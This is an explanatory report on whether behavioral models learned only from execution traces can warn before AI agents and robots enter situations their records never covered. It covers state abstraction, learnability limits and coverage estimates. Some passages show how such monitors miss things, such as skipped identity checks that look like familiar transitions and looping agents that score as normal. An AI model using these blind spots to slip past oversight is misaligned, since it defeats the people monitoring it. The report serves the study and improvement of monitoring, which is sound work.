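# Can a behavioral model learned only from traces warn before an AI system enters unseen regions?

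## What are traces, behavioral models and unseen regions?

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates, so that a person or another program can step in before damage spreads. Engineers have long done this with ordinary software, and they now do it with systems that act through machine learning, such as robots, self-driving vehicles and language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps and calls tools such as a browser or a database. Some monitors use only the records that such a system leaves behind. An engineer gathers records of ordinary operation, fits a statistical model of how the system usually behaves, and compares new behavior with the model. It is easy to see how this could reveal that something odd has already happened, but much less clear that it can give a warning beforehand, while the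 system is still in situations that the records cover.

### A trace, and a model fitted to it

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) describes a hypothetical household agent that puts water on to boil and is then asked to fetch a package from the front porch. A safety rule forbids the agent to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

One execution of the agent from start to finish is a *run*. The time-ordered record of a run, with its observations and actions, is a *trace*. Here is an invented one, from an evening on which nothing went wrong:

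| Time | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | in kitchen, stove off | fill pot |
| 18:02 | in kitchen, stove off | turn stove on |
| 18:03 | in kitchen, stove on, user asks for package | walk to porch |
| 18:04 | on porch, stove on | pick up package |
| 18:06 | on porch, stove on | walk to kitchen |
| 18:07 | in kitchen, stove on | turn stove off |

During a run, a monitor has only the part of the trace written so far. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this part a prefix and writes it $\tau_{:t} = (q, c_1, \ldots, c_t)$, where $q$ is the task and each step $c_t$ pairs an action with the resulting observation. Traces of language-model agents are long and wordy, so researchers usually compress them before fitting a model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces each message with a single symbol, such as the name of the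 tool the agent called. This took only 6 to 42 different symbols per dataset across twelve public datasets.

A *behavioral model* describes how a system usually behaves, and an engineer fits it to traces without access to the system's code or weights. The simplest kind lists states, the transitions between them, and a count for each transition. For the stove task, Wang and Wei counted 184 transitions out of the state "in the kitchen, stove off", of which 31 led to a lit stove. The estimated probability of that step is therefore 31/184, or about 17%.

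Steps that never occurred need some number too. Cho and colleagues add one to every count before dividing:

$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + 1}{\sum_{a'} C(q,a') + |\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $q$ is a state, $C(q,a)$ is the number of times activity $a$ followed it, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of symbols. With 184 recorded departures and ten symbols, an activity that never followed the state still gets a probability of 1/194, about half a percent. That probability comes from the formula, not from observed behavior. Traces contain only examples of what happened, so a zero count may mean that the step is impossible, that it is rare, or that the conditions for it have not yet occurred.

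Two other kinds of behavioral model do not use a list of states. A *density model* scores how typical an observation or a whole trace is of the training data. A *world model* predicts the next observation from the history and the chosen action. *Surprise* measures how far the actual observation is from that prediction.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

An *unseen region* is a set of situations that the recorded traces do not cover, or barely cover. What counts as "not covered" depends on the model:

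- A *state abstraction* maps many detailed situations to a small set of discrete states. A situation is unseen if its state has a count of zero.
- For a density model, an observation $o_t$ is unseen if its density $p(o_t)$ falls below some threshold.
- For a world model, it is a step that is unseen: the surprise $-\log p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, given the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$, exceeds a threshold.

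These tests can disagree about the same situation. Suppose the longest recorded absence with the stove on lasted five minutes and fifty seconds, and the abstraction sorts absences into three-minute bins. At six minutes the agent enters a state with a count of zero. But a density model that works on the raw number of seconds gives 360 nearly the same score as 350, and a world model would predict the step from 359 to 360.

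Suppose someone fits a green bulb in the kitchen before the run begins. No recorded camera image looks like this, so the density is low. But the state "in the kitchen, stove on" is among the most common on record. A world model that has learned that colors persist will predict each green frame from the one before.

A gas fault that puts out the stove while the agent is on the porch gives the opposite pattern. The traces include many moments on the porch with the stove lit and many with it off, so neither the state nor the observation is new. But in every trace, a lit stove went off only after the agent turned the knob, so a world model assigns a very low probability to the stove going out on its own.

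The same split turns up in experiments. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared a score for transitions with a score for single observations on a simulated needle-pickup task. When they made the needle slip, the transition score from the wrist camera caught 20 of 20 failures and the observation score caught 4. When they started the needle in an unusual position and used the fixed camera, the observation score caught 19 of 20 and the transition score 3. A likely reason is that a history which is abnormal from the start makes the next abnormal frame easy to predict. (From the wrist camera both scores caught all 20 of these, so the gap depends on the view as well.)

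Many papers call all of this *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, meaning unlikely to have come from the process that produced the training data. The term has no sharp boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images in stages, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in that series marks the point at which the images leave the distribution, so someone has to choose it.

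"Unseen" also means missing from the records, not new to the world. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, trained an agent in a small grid world to walk from the left side through a door to a goal on the right. The agent never had a reason to look back, so when it later started on the right, their monitor flagged the back of the door as novel, although the door had been there all along. That alarm is correct if the monitor is supposed to report gaps in its records, but false if it is supposed to report changes in the world. After they trained an agent from both sides of the map, detection accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 in a related test where the novelty was a goal that no longer worked.

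### Entry, failure and harm

Entry into an unseen region, failure at the task, and unsafe behavior (*harm* for short) are easy to confuse. In the example below, they happen at different times during one evening.

| Time | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:05 | agent leaves the kitchen, stove on | none, the records cover this |
| 18:11 | absence outlasts every recorded one | entry |
| 18:15 | absence passes ten minutes, which breaks the rule | harm |
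| 18:25 | pot boils dry, dinner is ruined | task failure |

The three can occur in any order, and each can occur alone. If the agent returns at 18:13, it has entered an unseen region but done nothing wrong. It can also fail without entering one, by burning the dinner while standing at the stove, as it did on several recorded evenings. And it can stay away for twelve minutes and still serve a good meal.

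Guérin and colleagues point out that image classifiers often get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar ones wrong. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) accordingly lists the detection of errors on familiar data as a separate problem with its own literature. PrefixGuard provides counts that show the gap between failure and harm. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of customer-service agents in a simulated shop against five rules, one of which says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to the owner's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark scored as successes, 21 broke at least one rule, and a perfect detector of task failure would have flagged none of them. Of the 94 failures, 75 broke no rules.

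An alarm can therefore come before entry, between entry and harm, or after harm, and "early warning" does not specify which. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, assume that their model's error grows as a car approaches unseen regions, but they measure how early a warning is relative to the crash or the departure from the road. For *ActProbe* (2026), a monitor for robot policies, a warning is early if it comes before a failure becomes visually recognizable. PrefixGuard measures how early an alarm is by counting back from the end of the failed run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, wants an alarm when an agent starts to go off course, some steps before the task fails.

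Other monitors are designed only to raise alarms promptly. In the surgical study, alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, and the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. None of these studies measures how long before *entry* an alarm comes. Zollicoffer and colleagues do measure from entry, but they count the steps after it.

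A run can still recover after an alarm, as some did in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026). This is a good reason to treat a warning as a chance to intervene, not as a signal to stop the run automatically.

### Measuring an alarm

*Lead time* is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of, $t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$, so it is almost meaningless unless the event is named. If the alarm comes after the event, the gap is called *detection delay*. Suppose the monitor in the kitchen sounds at 18:12. Its lead time is three minutes if the event is harm and thirteen if the event is task failure. If the event is entry into the unseen region, the alarm has a detection delay of one minute.

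The units of lead also differ. Wang and Wei report it in seconds before a violation, while PrefixGuard reports the share of a failed run that remains after the alarm. An alarm at step 13 of 20 therefore scores 7/20, or 0.35, and a failed run without an alarm scores zero.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and it too depends on whether a case is a step or a whole run. If a monitor wrongly alarms on 1% of steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of harmless fifty-step runs. The rate also depends on who decides what is harmless. PrefixGuard counts any alarm on a successful run as false, so an alarm on one of the 21 successful runs that broke rules would have counted as false.

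Many studies set the threshold by *conformal calibration*. They hold out some familiar runs from training, record each run's highest score, and set the threshold so that at most a chosen share of new familiar runs should exceed it. With 19 calibration runs and a target of 5%, as in the surgical study, the threshold is the highest of the 19 peak scores. The guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs.

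*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one, with a tie counted as half. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. For example, if three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, there are nine pairs to compare. The failed run at 0.9 scores higher in three pairs, the one at 0.6 in two, and the one at 0.4 in one, with one tie. The AUROC is therefore 6.5/9, or about 0.72, where 0.5 would be chance.

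A monitor can reach a good AUROC just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose two tasks have ten runs each, and eight runs fail on the hard task and two on the easy one. A monitor that gives every run of the hard task 0.8 and every run of the easy task 0.2 reaches an AUROC of 0.80 over all twenty runs, although it cannot tell apart runs of the same task. Its *within-task AUROC*, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model, is 0.5.

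A subtler problem is that a monitor can score well just by tracking how long a run lasts. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares FIPER, a published failure detector for robots, with a monitor that only counts steps. On a task called PushT, the step counter had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 and FIPER 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Successful runs ended on success, while every failed run continued to the 38-step limit, so a long run was by itself a sign of failure. In a new test on 816 runs, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run, and the counter's score rose from 0.50 to 0.97.

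Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that failing runs are also longer for language-model agents. A high score over complete runs is therefore not evidence that a monitor warns early. A fairer test compares runs that are still going at the same step, where a step counter scores exactly 0.5.

### What "only from traces" rules out

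A monitor learned only from traces cannot use the system's weights or internal activations, expert-written rules about what is dangerous, or labeled failures. Each restriction has a practical reason. Companies that rent a model through an interface never hold its weights. Expert rules and labeled failures cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of or suffered, so they are a poor guide to an unseen region.

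The restrictions also exclude an agent's internal states, which Naagarajan and Streif found were better than transcript length and text similarity at detecting failure on their agent benchmark. Dubey accepts this point about internal signals but replies that only observable records are available without the weights.

Most published monitors relax at least one condition. Even *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which deliberately uses no internal signals, trains on labels that mark the first uncorrected critical error in a run. Results from such monitors do not carry over to a monitor that has only traces, so this report needs to note what each study used.

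| Monitor | What it used besides unlabeled traces | Event for which it was timed or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey | a selection of healthy runs | onset of the failure |
| Surgical monitor, Huang and colleagues | a selection of successful runs | onset of the failure |
| Stocco and Calzana | a selection of normal driving | crash or departure from the road |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | the agent's own world model | first observable change |
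| PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues | a success or failure label for each run | end of a failed run |
| *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* | labels for critical errors | task failure |
| Wang and Wei | expert predicates and a definition of "unsafe" | safety violation |

The first three rows come closest to meeting the condition, but they don't quite meet it, because someone must decide which runs were healthy before fitting a model to them, and that decision is a kind of label. The label is easy to get because it requires no example of the danger, but it can be wrong. If someone had picked the healthy runs in the simulated shop by task success, the model would have learned from 21 rule-breaking runs as examples of normal behavior.

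## How much can recorded traces say about what they never recorded?

Suppose someone sorts the runs perfectly, so that every trace used for fitting comes from a healthy run. The model then has many examples of normal behavior and none of anything else. Mathematicians have studied learning from such one-sided examples since the 1960s, and have proved some limits that hold for every method, however large the model. Traces are still quite useful for a narrower task, estimating how often something new will turn up while conditions stay the same.

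### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from examples. A *language* here is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, so the set of all traces a system could normally produce is a language whose letters are tool calls. The learner starts with a class of candidate languages, receives strings one at a time, and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again. Gold called this *identification in the limit*.

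Gold compared two ways of presenting a language. A *text* lists only strings that belong to the language, in any order, and includes each of them at least once. A collection of traces is the beginning of a text. An *informant* goes through all strings and labels each one as inside or outside the language. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, even the large class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant, but not even the class of regular languages, which finite-state machines can recognize, is learnable from a text.

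The proof is short, and Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets it out in a form that carries over to the kitchen. Let $L_n$ be the normal behavior of an agent that checks the pot at most $n$ times per run, and $L_\infty$ that of an agent with no limit on checks. Each set contains the one before it:

$$L_1 \subset L_2 \subset L_3 \subset \cdots \subset L_\infty$$

No algorithm can identify every one of these, because an adversary can choose the runs so that it fails on at least one. The adversary gives the algorithm runs from $L_1$ until it settles on $L_1$, then adds runs with two checks until it settles on $L_2$, and so on. If the algorithm always moves to the next language, the adversary can arrange for every possible run to appear at some stage. The sequence is then a text for $L_\infty$, and the algorithm never stops changing its guess. If the algorithm instead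 jumps to $L_\infty$ at some stage and stays there, the adversary shows runs from the current $L_n$ forever, and the guess stays wrong.

For a monitor, $L_3$ and $L_\infty$ differ in whether a fourth check of the pot is normal. The monitor can easily detect that no trace contains a fourth check. Gold's theorem concerns the harder problem of judging whether that check is ordinary behavior that happens to be missing from the records.

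People often read more into the theorem than Gold proved. Johnson points out that it applies to classes of languages and never to a single language, since an algorithm that always gives the same answer "learns" that one language. Learnability doesn't depend on complexity either. An infinite class of languages that share no strings is easy to learn because the first string identifies the language. The theorem requires the learner to eventually be exactly right for every possible order of examples, with no time limit. Johnson compares it to Gödel's theorem, which doesn't prevent people from building useful calculators.

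Cho and colleagues' claim that positive examples alone make identification impossible is therefore a little loose, and their own models are a counterexample of sorts. Each model is a graph of which symbols directly follow which. A fixed set of symbols allows only finitely many such graphs, so an algorithm that adds each new pair as it occurs will eventually have the right one. But even the right graph can permit behavior that the agent would never produce. Once a trace contains "check pot, wait, check pot", the graph has a loop that permits any number of checks, even if the agent has a limit. The method succeeds because it doesn't distinguish limited from unlimited repetition, which is the distinction that made the problem hard. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that they do not recover the automaton that generated the traces.

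They also ran two older algorithms, EDSM and RPNI, on agent traces alone, although both need counterexamples to work properly. EDSM merged everything into a single state, which accepts any trace, so a monitor built on it would never raise an alarm. RPNI hardly merged at all. On traces from a simulated telecom help desk, it reached a two-minute time limit with 63,897 states, and the resulting model could replay only 49% of the steps in held-out runs, so a monitor built on it would raise alarms constantly. Gold's theorem is about infinite sequences of examples, so it does not strictly force these results, but something other than the traces has to determine how far a model generalizes.

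*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a result closer to monitoring. A detector sees examples from an unknown set $K$ of correct statements and can check whether any given statement is among the outputs $G$ of a language model. It must eventually decide whether $G$ lies entirely inside $K$. This is possible for exactly those collections of candidates for $K$ that are identifiable in Gold's sense. If we read "normal traces" for "correct statements", deciding whether a deployed system ever leaves normal behavior is as hard as learning exactly what normal behavior is.

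Detection is easy for some collections, including one that Karbasi and colleagues present as impossible. The candidates in that collection are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the number whose multiples are being shown, so a detector exists.

Karbasi and colleagues showed that the detector can succeed for every countable collection when it also gets labeled incorrect statements. If the labeled examples are independent random draws, the chance of identifying the wrong set can fall exponentially with their number, according to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). These results support collecting labeled failures to some extent, but the labels in the theorems eventually cover the whole domain, so no region stays unseen. A few hundred labeled failures from familiar kitchens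 cover far less.

### When OOD detection is learnable

A practical monitor can tolerate some mistakes. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can at least approach the lowest possible error rate. Its training data come from a familiar distribution. In deployment, a share $\alpha$ of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution, of which the detector has no examples. The risk of a detector $h$ is

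$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where, in the simplest case, $R^{\text{in}}$ is the share of familiar inputs that it flags and $R^{\text{out}}$ the share of unfamiliar inputs that it lets pass. OOD detection is *learnable* over a set of possible distribution pairs if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk on all of them as the familiar data grow.

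Fang and colleagues proved that this requires a linear condition, for every $\alpha$ below 1:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

It fails when familiar and unfamiliar situations overlap. Suppose that ordinary absences from the kitchen are spread evenly between zero and six minutes, and absences in some new kind of run between three and nine. A detector that flags nothing has $R^{\text{in}} = 0$, and one that flags everything has $R^{\text{out}} = 0$, so the right-hand side is zero. But if both kinds of run are equally common, no detector can have a risk below 0.25, because half the absences in each kind last between three and six minutes. Whether to flag those absences depends on how common the new kind of run is, and the recorded traces contain no information about that. The detector should let them pass if the new kind makes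 up 10% of runs and flag them if it makes up 90%.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar situations never overlap. They also proved that, without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adds matching impossibility results for AUROC, so ranking situations by a score instead of choosing a threshold does not avoid the problem. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

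The finite case matters for traces because a state abstraction has finitely many states. If no unfamiliar situation falls into a familiar state, a monitor can flag every state missing from the records, and with enough traces its false alarms disappear. That condition is hard to meet. For example, if an abstraction puts an unfamiliar burning pot in the same state as a familiar simmering pot, the familiar and unfamiliar situations overlap again.

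These results are gloomier than experience with real detectors, which often work reasonably well. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to explain the difference by separating two meanings of "learnable". Detection is *uniformly* learnable if one can state in advance how many examples a given accuracy requires. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if some finite number will do but nobody can name it beforehand. They disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that a mere lack of overlap does not guarantee even the weaker kind. Their positive results need more structure:

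| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density on one side | yes | yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
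| The same, and the familiar data have a density | yes | no, even with a bounded size |

The algorithm for the second row accepts a situation only if no distribution pair consistent with the records could make it unfamiliar. With a gap of more than $\tau$, it accepts everything within a distance $\tau$ of a recorded example and flags the rest. If the longest recorded absence is five minutes and fifty seconds and $\tau$ is thirty seconds, the alarm sounds after six minutes and twenty seconds. The extra information here is $\tau$, which the engineer has to assume because it depends on situations that nobody has recorded. Smoothness has to be assumed for the same reason. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. That is plausible for photographs of different kinds of objects, but I would not assume it for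 traces, where one changed argument in a tool call can separate a harmless run from a dangerous one.

### How often will something new turn up?

Estimating how often something new will appear requires much weaker assumptions than recognizing it when it does. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the estimation problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimator is still the most popular one and, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

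For traces it works as follows. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a run contains transition $j$ at least once. After $N$ independent runs, the expected number of transitions in the next run that no earlier trace contains is

$$U_N = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^N$$

because transition $j$ must be absent $N$ times and then occur. Nobody knows the $p_j$. But let $K_1$ be the number of transitions that occur in exactly one of the $N$ traces. Its expected value is

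$$\mathbb{E}[K_1] = \sum_j N p_j (1-p_j)^{N-1} = N\,U_{N-1}$$

so $K_1/N$ estimates $U_{N-1}$, which for large $N$ is almost the same as $U_N$. There is also a way to see this without algebra. Take one trace out of the pile at random and count its transitions that appear in none of the others. On average the count is exactly $K_1/N$, and the next run should look like a trace taken out of the pile.

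Suppose that 1,000 traces include 12 transitions that each occur in exactly one trace. The next trace should then contain about 12/1,000, or 0.012, new transitions. If the twelve arose independently, the standard error is about $\sqrt{12}/1000$, or 0.0035. The 0.012 is an expected count, not the probability that the next trace contains anything new. The two are about equal if the twelve transitions come from twelve different traces. If they all come from one trace, only one trace in 1,000 contained a transition found in no other trace, and the estimated probability is 0.001.

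The count is by trace because steps within a run depend on each other. An agent stuck in a loop can repeat an unusual transition forty times, which makes it look common in a count of steps. For a system that produces one long trace instead of many short ones, *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) develops a windowed version of the estimate. The error of this version depends on how quickly the system's earlier states stop affecting its later ones.

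An engineer also has to count transitions before cleaning the data. Cho and colleagues delete any transition that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state. This makes the model tidier but removes most of the counts that the Good–Turing estimate needs. The monitor will also treat the deleted transitions as unseen when they recur.

If the event of interest has never happened, there is a simpler tool. Suppose that none of $n$ independent runs broke the ten-minute stove rule. If the true probability were $p$, such a clean record would have probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

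$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, 1,000 runs without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate per run. A company that runs its agents 10,000 times a day could still see 30 violations daily, and it would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million. The rule also applies to novelty, provided the engineer fits the model first and then replays 1,000 fresh runs through it.

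### How many traces are enough?

Cho and colleagues approach coverage from the other direction and ask how many traces an engineer needs to see every transition. Suppose there are $r$ transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The probability that $N$ independent traces all miss a given one is at most $(1-p_{\min})^N$, which is at most $e^{-Np_{\min}}$. The probability that they miss at least one of the $r$ is no larger than the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is at most $r e^{-Np_{\min}}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

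$$N \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

For SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs in code, they use $r = 51$, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. This gives $N = \ln(r/\delta)/p_{\min} = \ln(1020)/0.01 \approx 693$, which matches the number they report. They found empirically that the slight dependence between real traces raises the requirement by about 11%, to roughly 770.

The bound covers only the first sighting of a transition. The method deletes transitions seen just once, so a transition that never repeats within a run must usually appear in two traces to stay in the model. The same argument for two sightings gives a bound of about 920 traces.

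Covering rarer transitions takes many more traces than raising confidence does. Cutting $\delta$ tenfold adds 230 traces to the 693, while cutting $p_{\min}$ tenfold raises the total to 6,928. More importantly, $p_{\min}$ is an assumption, and the bound does not apply to anything rarer. A transition that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 93% chance of being missing from 693 traces. One such transition hardly matters, but if there are 200 of them and they occur independently, about 2% of runs will contain at least one. SWE-agent's traces have a similar tail of rare events. After a few hundred traces, the model could replay nearly all held-out steps, but it kept gaining new states as rare commands appeared.

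### When deployment changes

All of these estimates assume that the next run could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. A new tool, model version or group of users breaks this assumption, and the estimates then describe the system as it was before the change.

When the distribution of runs changes, the chance that a run contains something new can rise by at most $d$, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event). For example, if the old chance was 0.012 and 5% of runs now come from a household with a kind of stove that the traces never included, the new chance could be as high as 0.062. The old estimate would still be useful if we had a trustworthy limit on $d$, but we cannot get one from the old traces.

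The estimates can also look best for systems whose traces cover the least. Suppose an early version of the household agent walks out with the stove on in one run out of 20. A thousand traces then contain about 50 examples of what happens next. After further training, it does this in one run out of 5,000, and a thousand traces have an 82% chance of containing no examples. The agent is safer and its behavior is more regular, so the Good–Turing estimate will probably fall. But if a guest now lights the stove while the agent is on the porch, the agent is in a situation its records do not cover. The grid-world agent that never saw the back of its own door had the same gap for the same reason.

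Keeping only healthy runs narrows the records further. When Cho and colleagues fitted one model to SWE-agent's successes and another to its failures, the two shared only about a fifth of their combined elements (Jaccard similarity 0.206). A monitor fitted only to the successes would therefore lack much of what happens in failed runs. This may help it detect failure, but it also means that behavior it treats as unseen may already have occurred in the runs that were left out.

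### How often, and in which run?

If conditions stay the same and 0.012 is exactly right, an operator who keeps the model fixed should expect about twelve unrecorded transitions in the next 1,000 runs. That helps in deciding whether to collect more traces or how many people to have on call. But the estimate assigns the same number to every run, so as a monitor it has an AUROC of 0.5.

To warn before a run leaves the situations covered by the records, a monitor needs some difference between runs that are about to leave and runs that are not. Novelty cannot provide that difference, because everything in the run up to that point is covered by definition. The opening steps of both kinds of run come from the same familiar situations, which is the overlap problem again. Even a perfect OOD detector, if it flags only what the records do not cover, can raise an alarm only when the run enters an unseen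 region. An earlier alarm has to come from familiar situations that tend to lead to unfamiliar ones.

Each of the twelve rare transitions in the records was new relative to all the other traces, so the steps just before it show what a run looks like when it is about to enter an unseen region. If eight of the twelve followed a failed tool call, and failed tool calls are otherwise uncommon, then a failed tool call is a reasonable warning sign. But twelve cases are not many to learn from, and all of them come from ordinary operation. A warning sign learned this way could easily fail when the agent moves to a different household, where new situations may begin without a failed tool call.

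## How does state abstraction flag an unfamiliar situation?

A kitchen camera almost never produces the same image twice, so counting raw images is of little use. The discrete states of a state abstraction do recur, so an engineer can count them, and a monitor can compare every new step with the counts. The monitor can also use the counts to forecast trouble. If a familiar state has often led to trouble, the monitor can raise an alarm there, before anything unfamiliar happens. But someone has to define trouble, and the forecast is only trustworthy for trouble that the traces already contain.

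### From traces to states

The engineer first decides which situations to treat as the same. Researchers have tried several ways:

- *Predicates* are yes-or-no questions. For the stove example in ProbGuard, Wang and colleagues ask whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent's absence has reached the time limit. A state is a list of answers, so $n$ questions give at most $2^n$ states.
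- *Clusters* put situations with similar numbers together. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, group situations in which an agent expects similar rewards from each of its possible actions.
- *Tool names* need the least work. Cho and colleagues simply use the agent's last activity as its state.

The engineer then converts each trace into a sequence of states, counts the transitions, and divides each count by the total for its starting state. The monitor looks up each new step as it arrives.

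Cho and colleagues explain their construction with the trace *user, search, edit, search, execute*. They first build a prefix tree, in which every different opening of a trace has its own node. This trace produces a root and five further nodes. Two of the five are "search" nodes, one reached after "user" and the other after "user, search, edit". They then merge all nodes that have the same last activity, which leaves five states (a start state and one for each activity) and these transitions:

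| From | To |
|---|---|
| start | user |
| user | search |
| search | edit, execute |
| edit | search |

The prefix tree accepts only the original trace and its prefixes. The merged automaton also accepts *user, search, execute* and allows any number of edits, because "search" and "edit" now form a loop. Merging treats the agent's next activity as depending only on its last one, so whatever followed one search may follow any other.

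Some assumption like this is necessary because whole runs rarely repeat. In both coding datasets that Cho and colleagues used, 82% of traces follow a path that no other trace follows. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 82% of new runs would also follow an unrecorded path, so a monitor that required a recorded path would raise an alarm on most of them. The merged automaton can replay a new path if each pair of neighboring activities in it is familiar, and it can replay 99.9% of the steps in held-out runs of SWE-agent.

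The model rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, but omissions are harder to catch. When Cho and colleagues deleted single steps from traces of the simulated telecom help desk, 39% of the altered traces still contained only recorded transitions. This matters for safety because when an agent skips an identity check, the steps before and after it may well form a familiar pair.

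The last step of the construction deletes transitions seen only once. In the one-trace example, "search" has two exits, each seen once. The algorithm deletes the one it checks first and keeps the other because it is the only exit left, so the automaton can no longer replay the trace it was built from. With thousands of traces, the rule barely affects replay, but a tool that the agent called only once keeps its state and usually loses the transition into it.

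### Three kinds of novelty and a forecast

Once the counts exist, a monitor can compute four different signals from them.

| Signal | Alarm condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen state | the current state has a count of zero | the agent calls a tool that no trace contains |
| Unseen transition | both states are on record, but never in this order | "user" directly after "search" |
| Improbable sequence | the steps have a low average probability | many rare transitions in one run |
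| Forecast | the model predicts a high chance of reaching a state labeled unsafe | the agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on |

Unseen states, unseen transitions and improbable sequences indicate that a situation is unfamiliar, while the forecast estimates how dangerous it is. The forecast can predict high danger in the most common state on record and low danger in a state that the agent has visited only twice.

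Suppose 30 traces of the coding agent contain 30 moves from "start" to "user", 30 from "user" to "search", 70 from "search" to "edit", 70 from "edit" back to "search", and 30 from "search" to "execute". With add-one smoothing over the four activities ("user", "search", "edit" and "execute"), the probability of "edit" after "search" is 71/104, "execute" is 31/104, and "user", which never followed "search", is 1/104.

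Cho and colleagues summarize a whole trace by its *cross-entropy*, the average surprise per step in bits:

$$\text{CE} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T}{T}, \qquad s_t = \log_2 \frac{1}{\hat{P}(a_t \mid q_t)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $s_t$ is the surprise of step $t$, $a_t$ is the activity at that step, and $q_t$ is the state just before it. The original trace scores 0.52 bits per step. If the agent goes back to the user instead of making an edit, the trace becomes *user, search, user, search, execute* and the score rises to 1.77, almost entirely because the unseen transition has a surprise of $\log_2 104$, or 6.7 bits.

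In a long run, one such step barely changes the average. SWE-agent's held-out runs average about 1.07 bits per step, so one 6.7-bit step in a fifty-step run raises the average only to 1.18. Cho and colleagues therefore also record the largest surprise in the run, the lowest transition probability, the share of highly surprising steps, and the change between the first and second halves.

A low score can also mislead. An agent stuck in the loop of searching and editing scores only about 0.31 bits per step, so it looks more normal than an agent that finishes the job. Cho and colleagues found that failed runs were longer than successful ones but mostly cycled through familiar states, and that the share of steps the automaton could replay predicted failure no better than chance.

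Smoothing causes a different problem. It gives each unseen transition a small probability, as if it were merely rare, and that probability depends on how often the agent visited the state. An unseen exit from "user", which has 30 recorded departures, gets 1/34, or 2.9%. If one of the 100 departures from "search" had led to "user", that recorded transition would get 2/104, or 1.9%. A monitor that flags transitions below 2.5% would flag the recorded transition and miss the unseen one.

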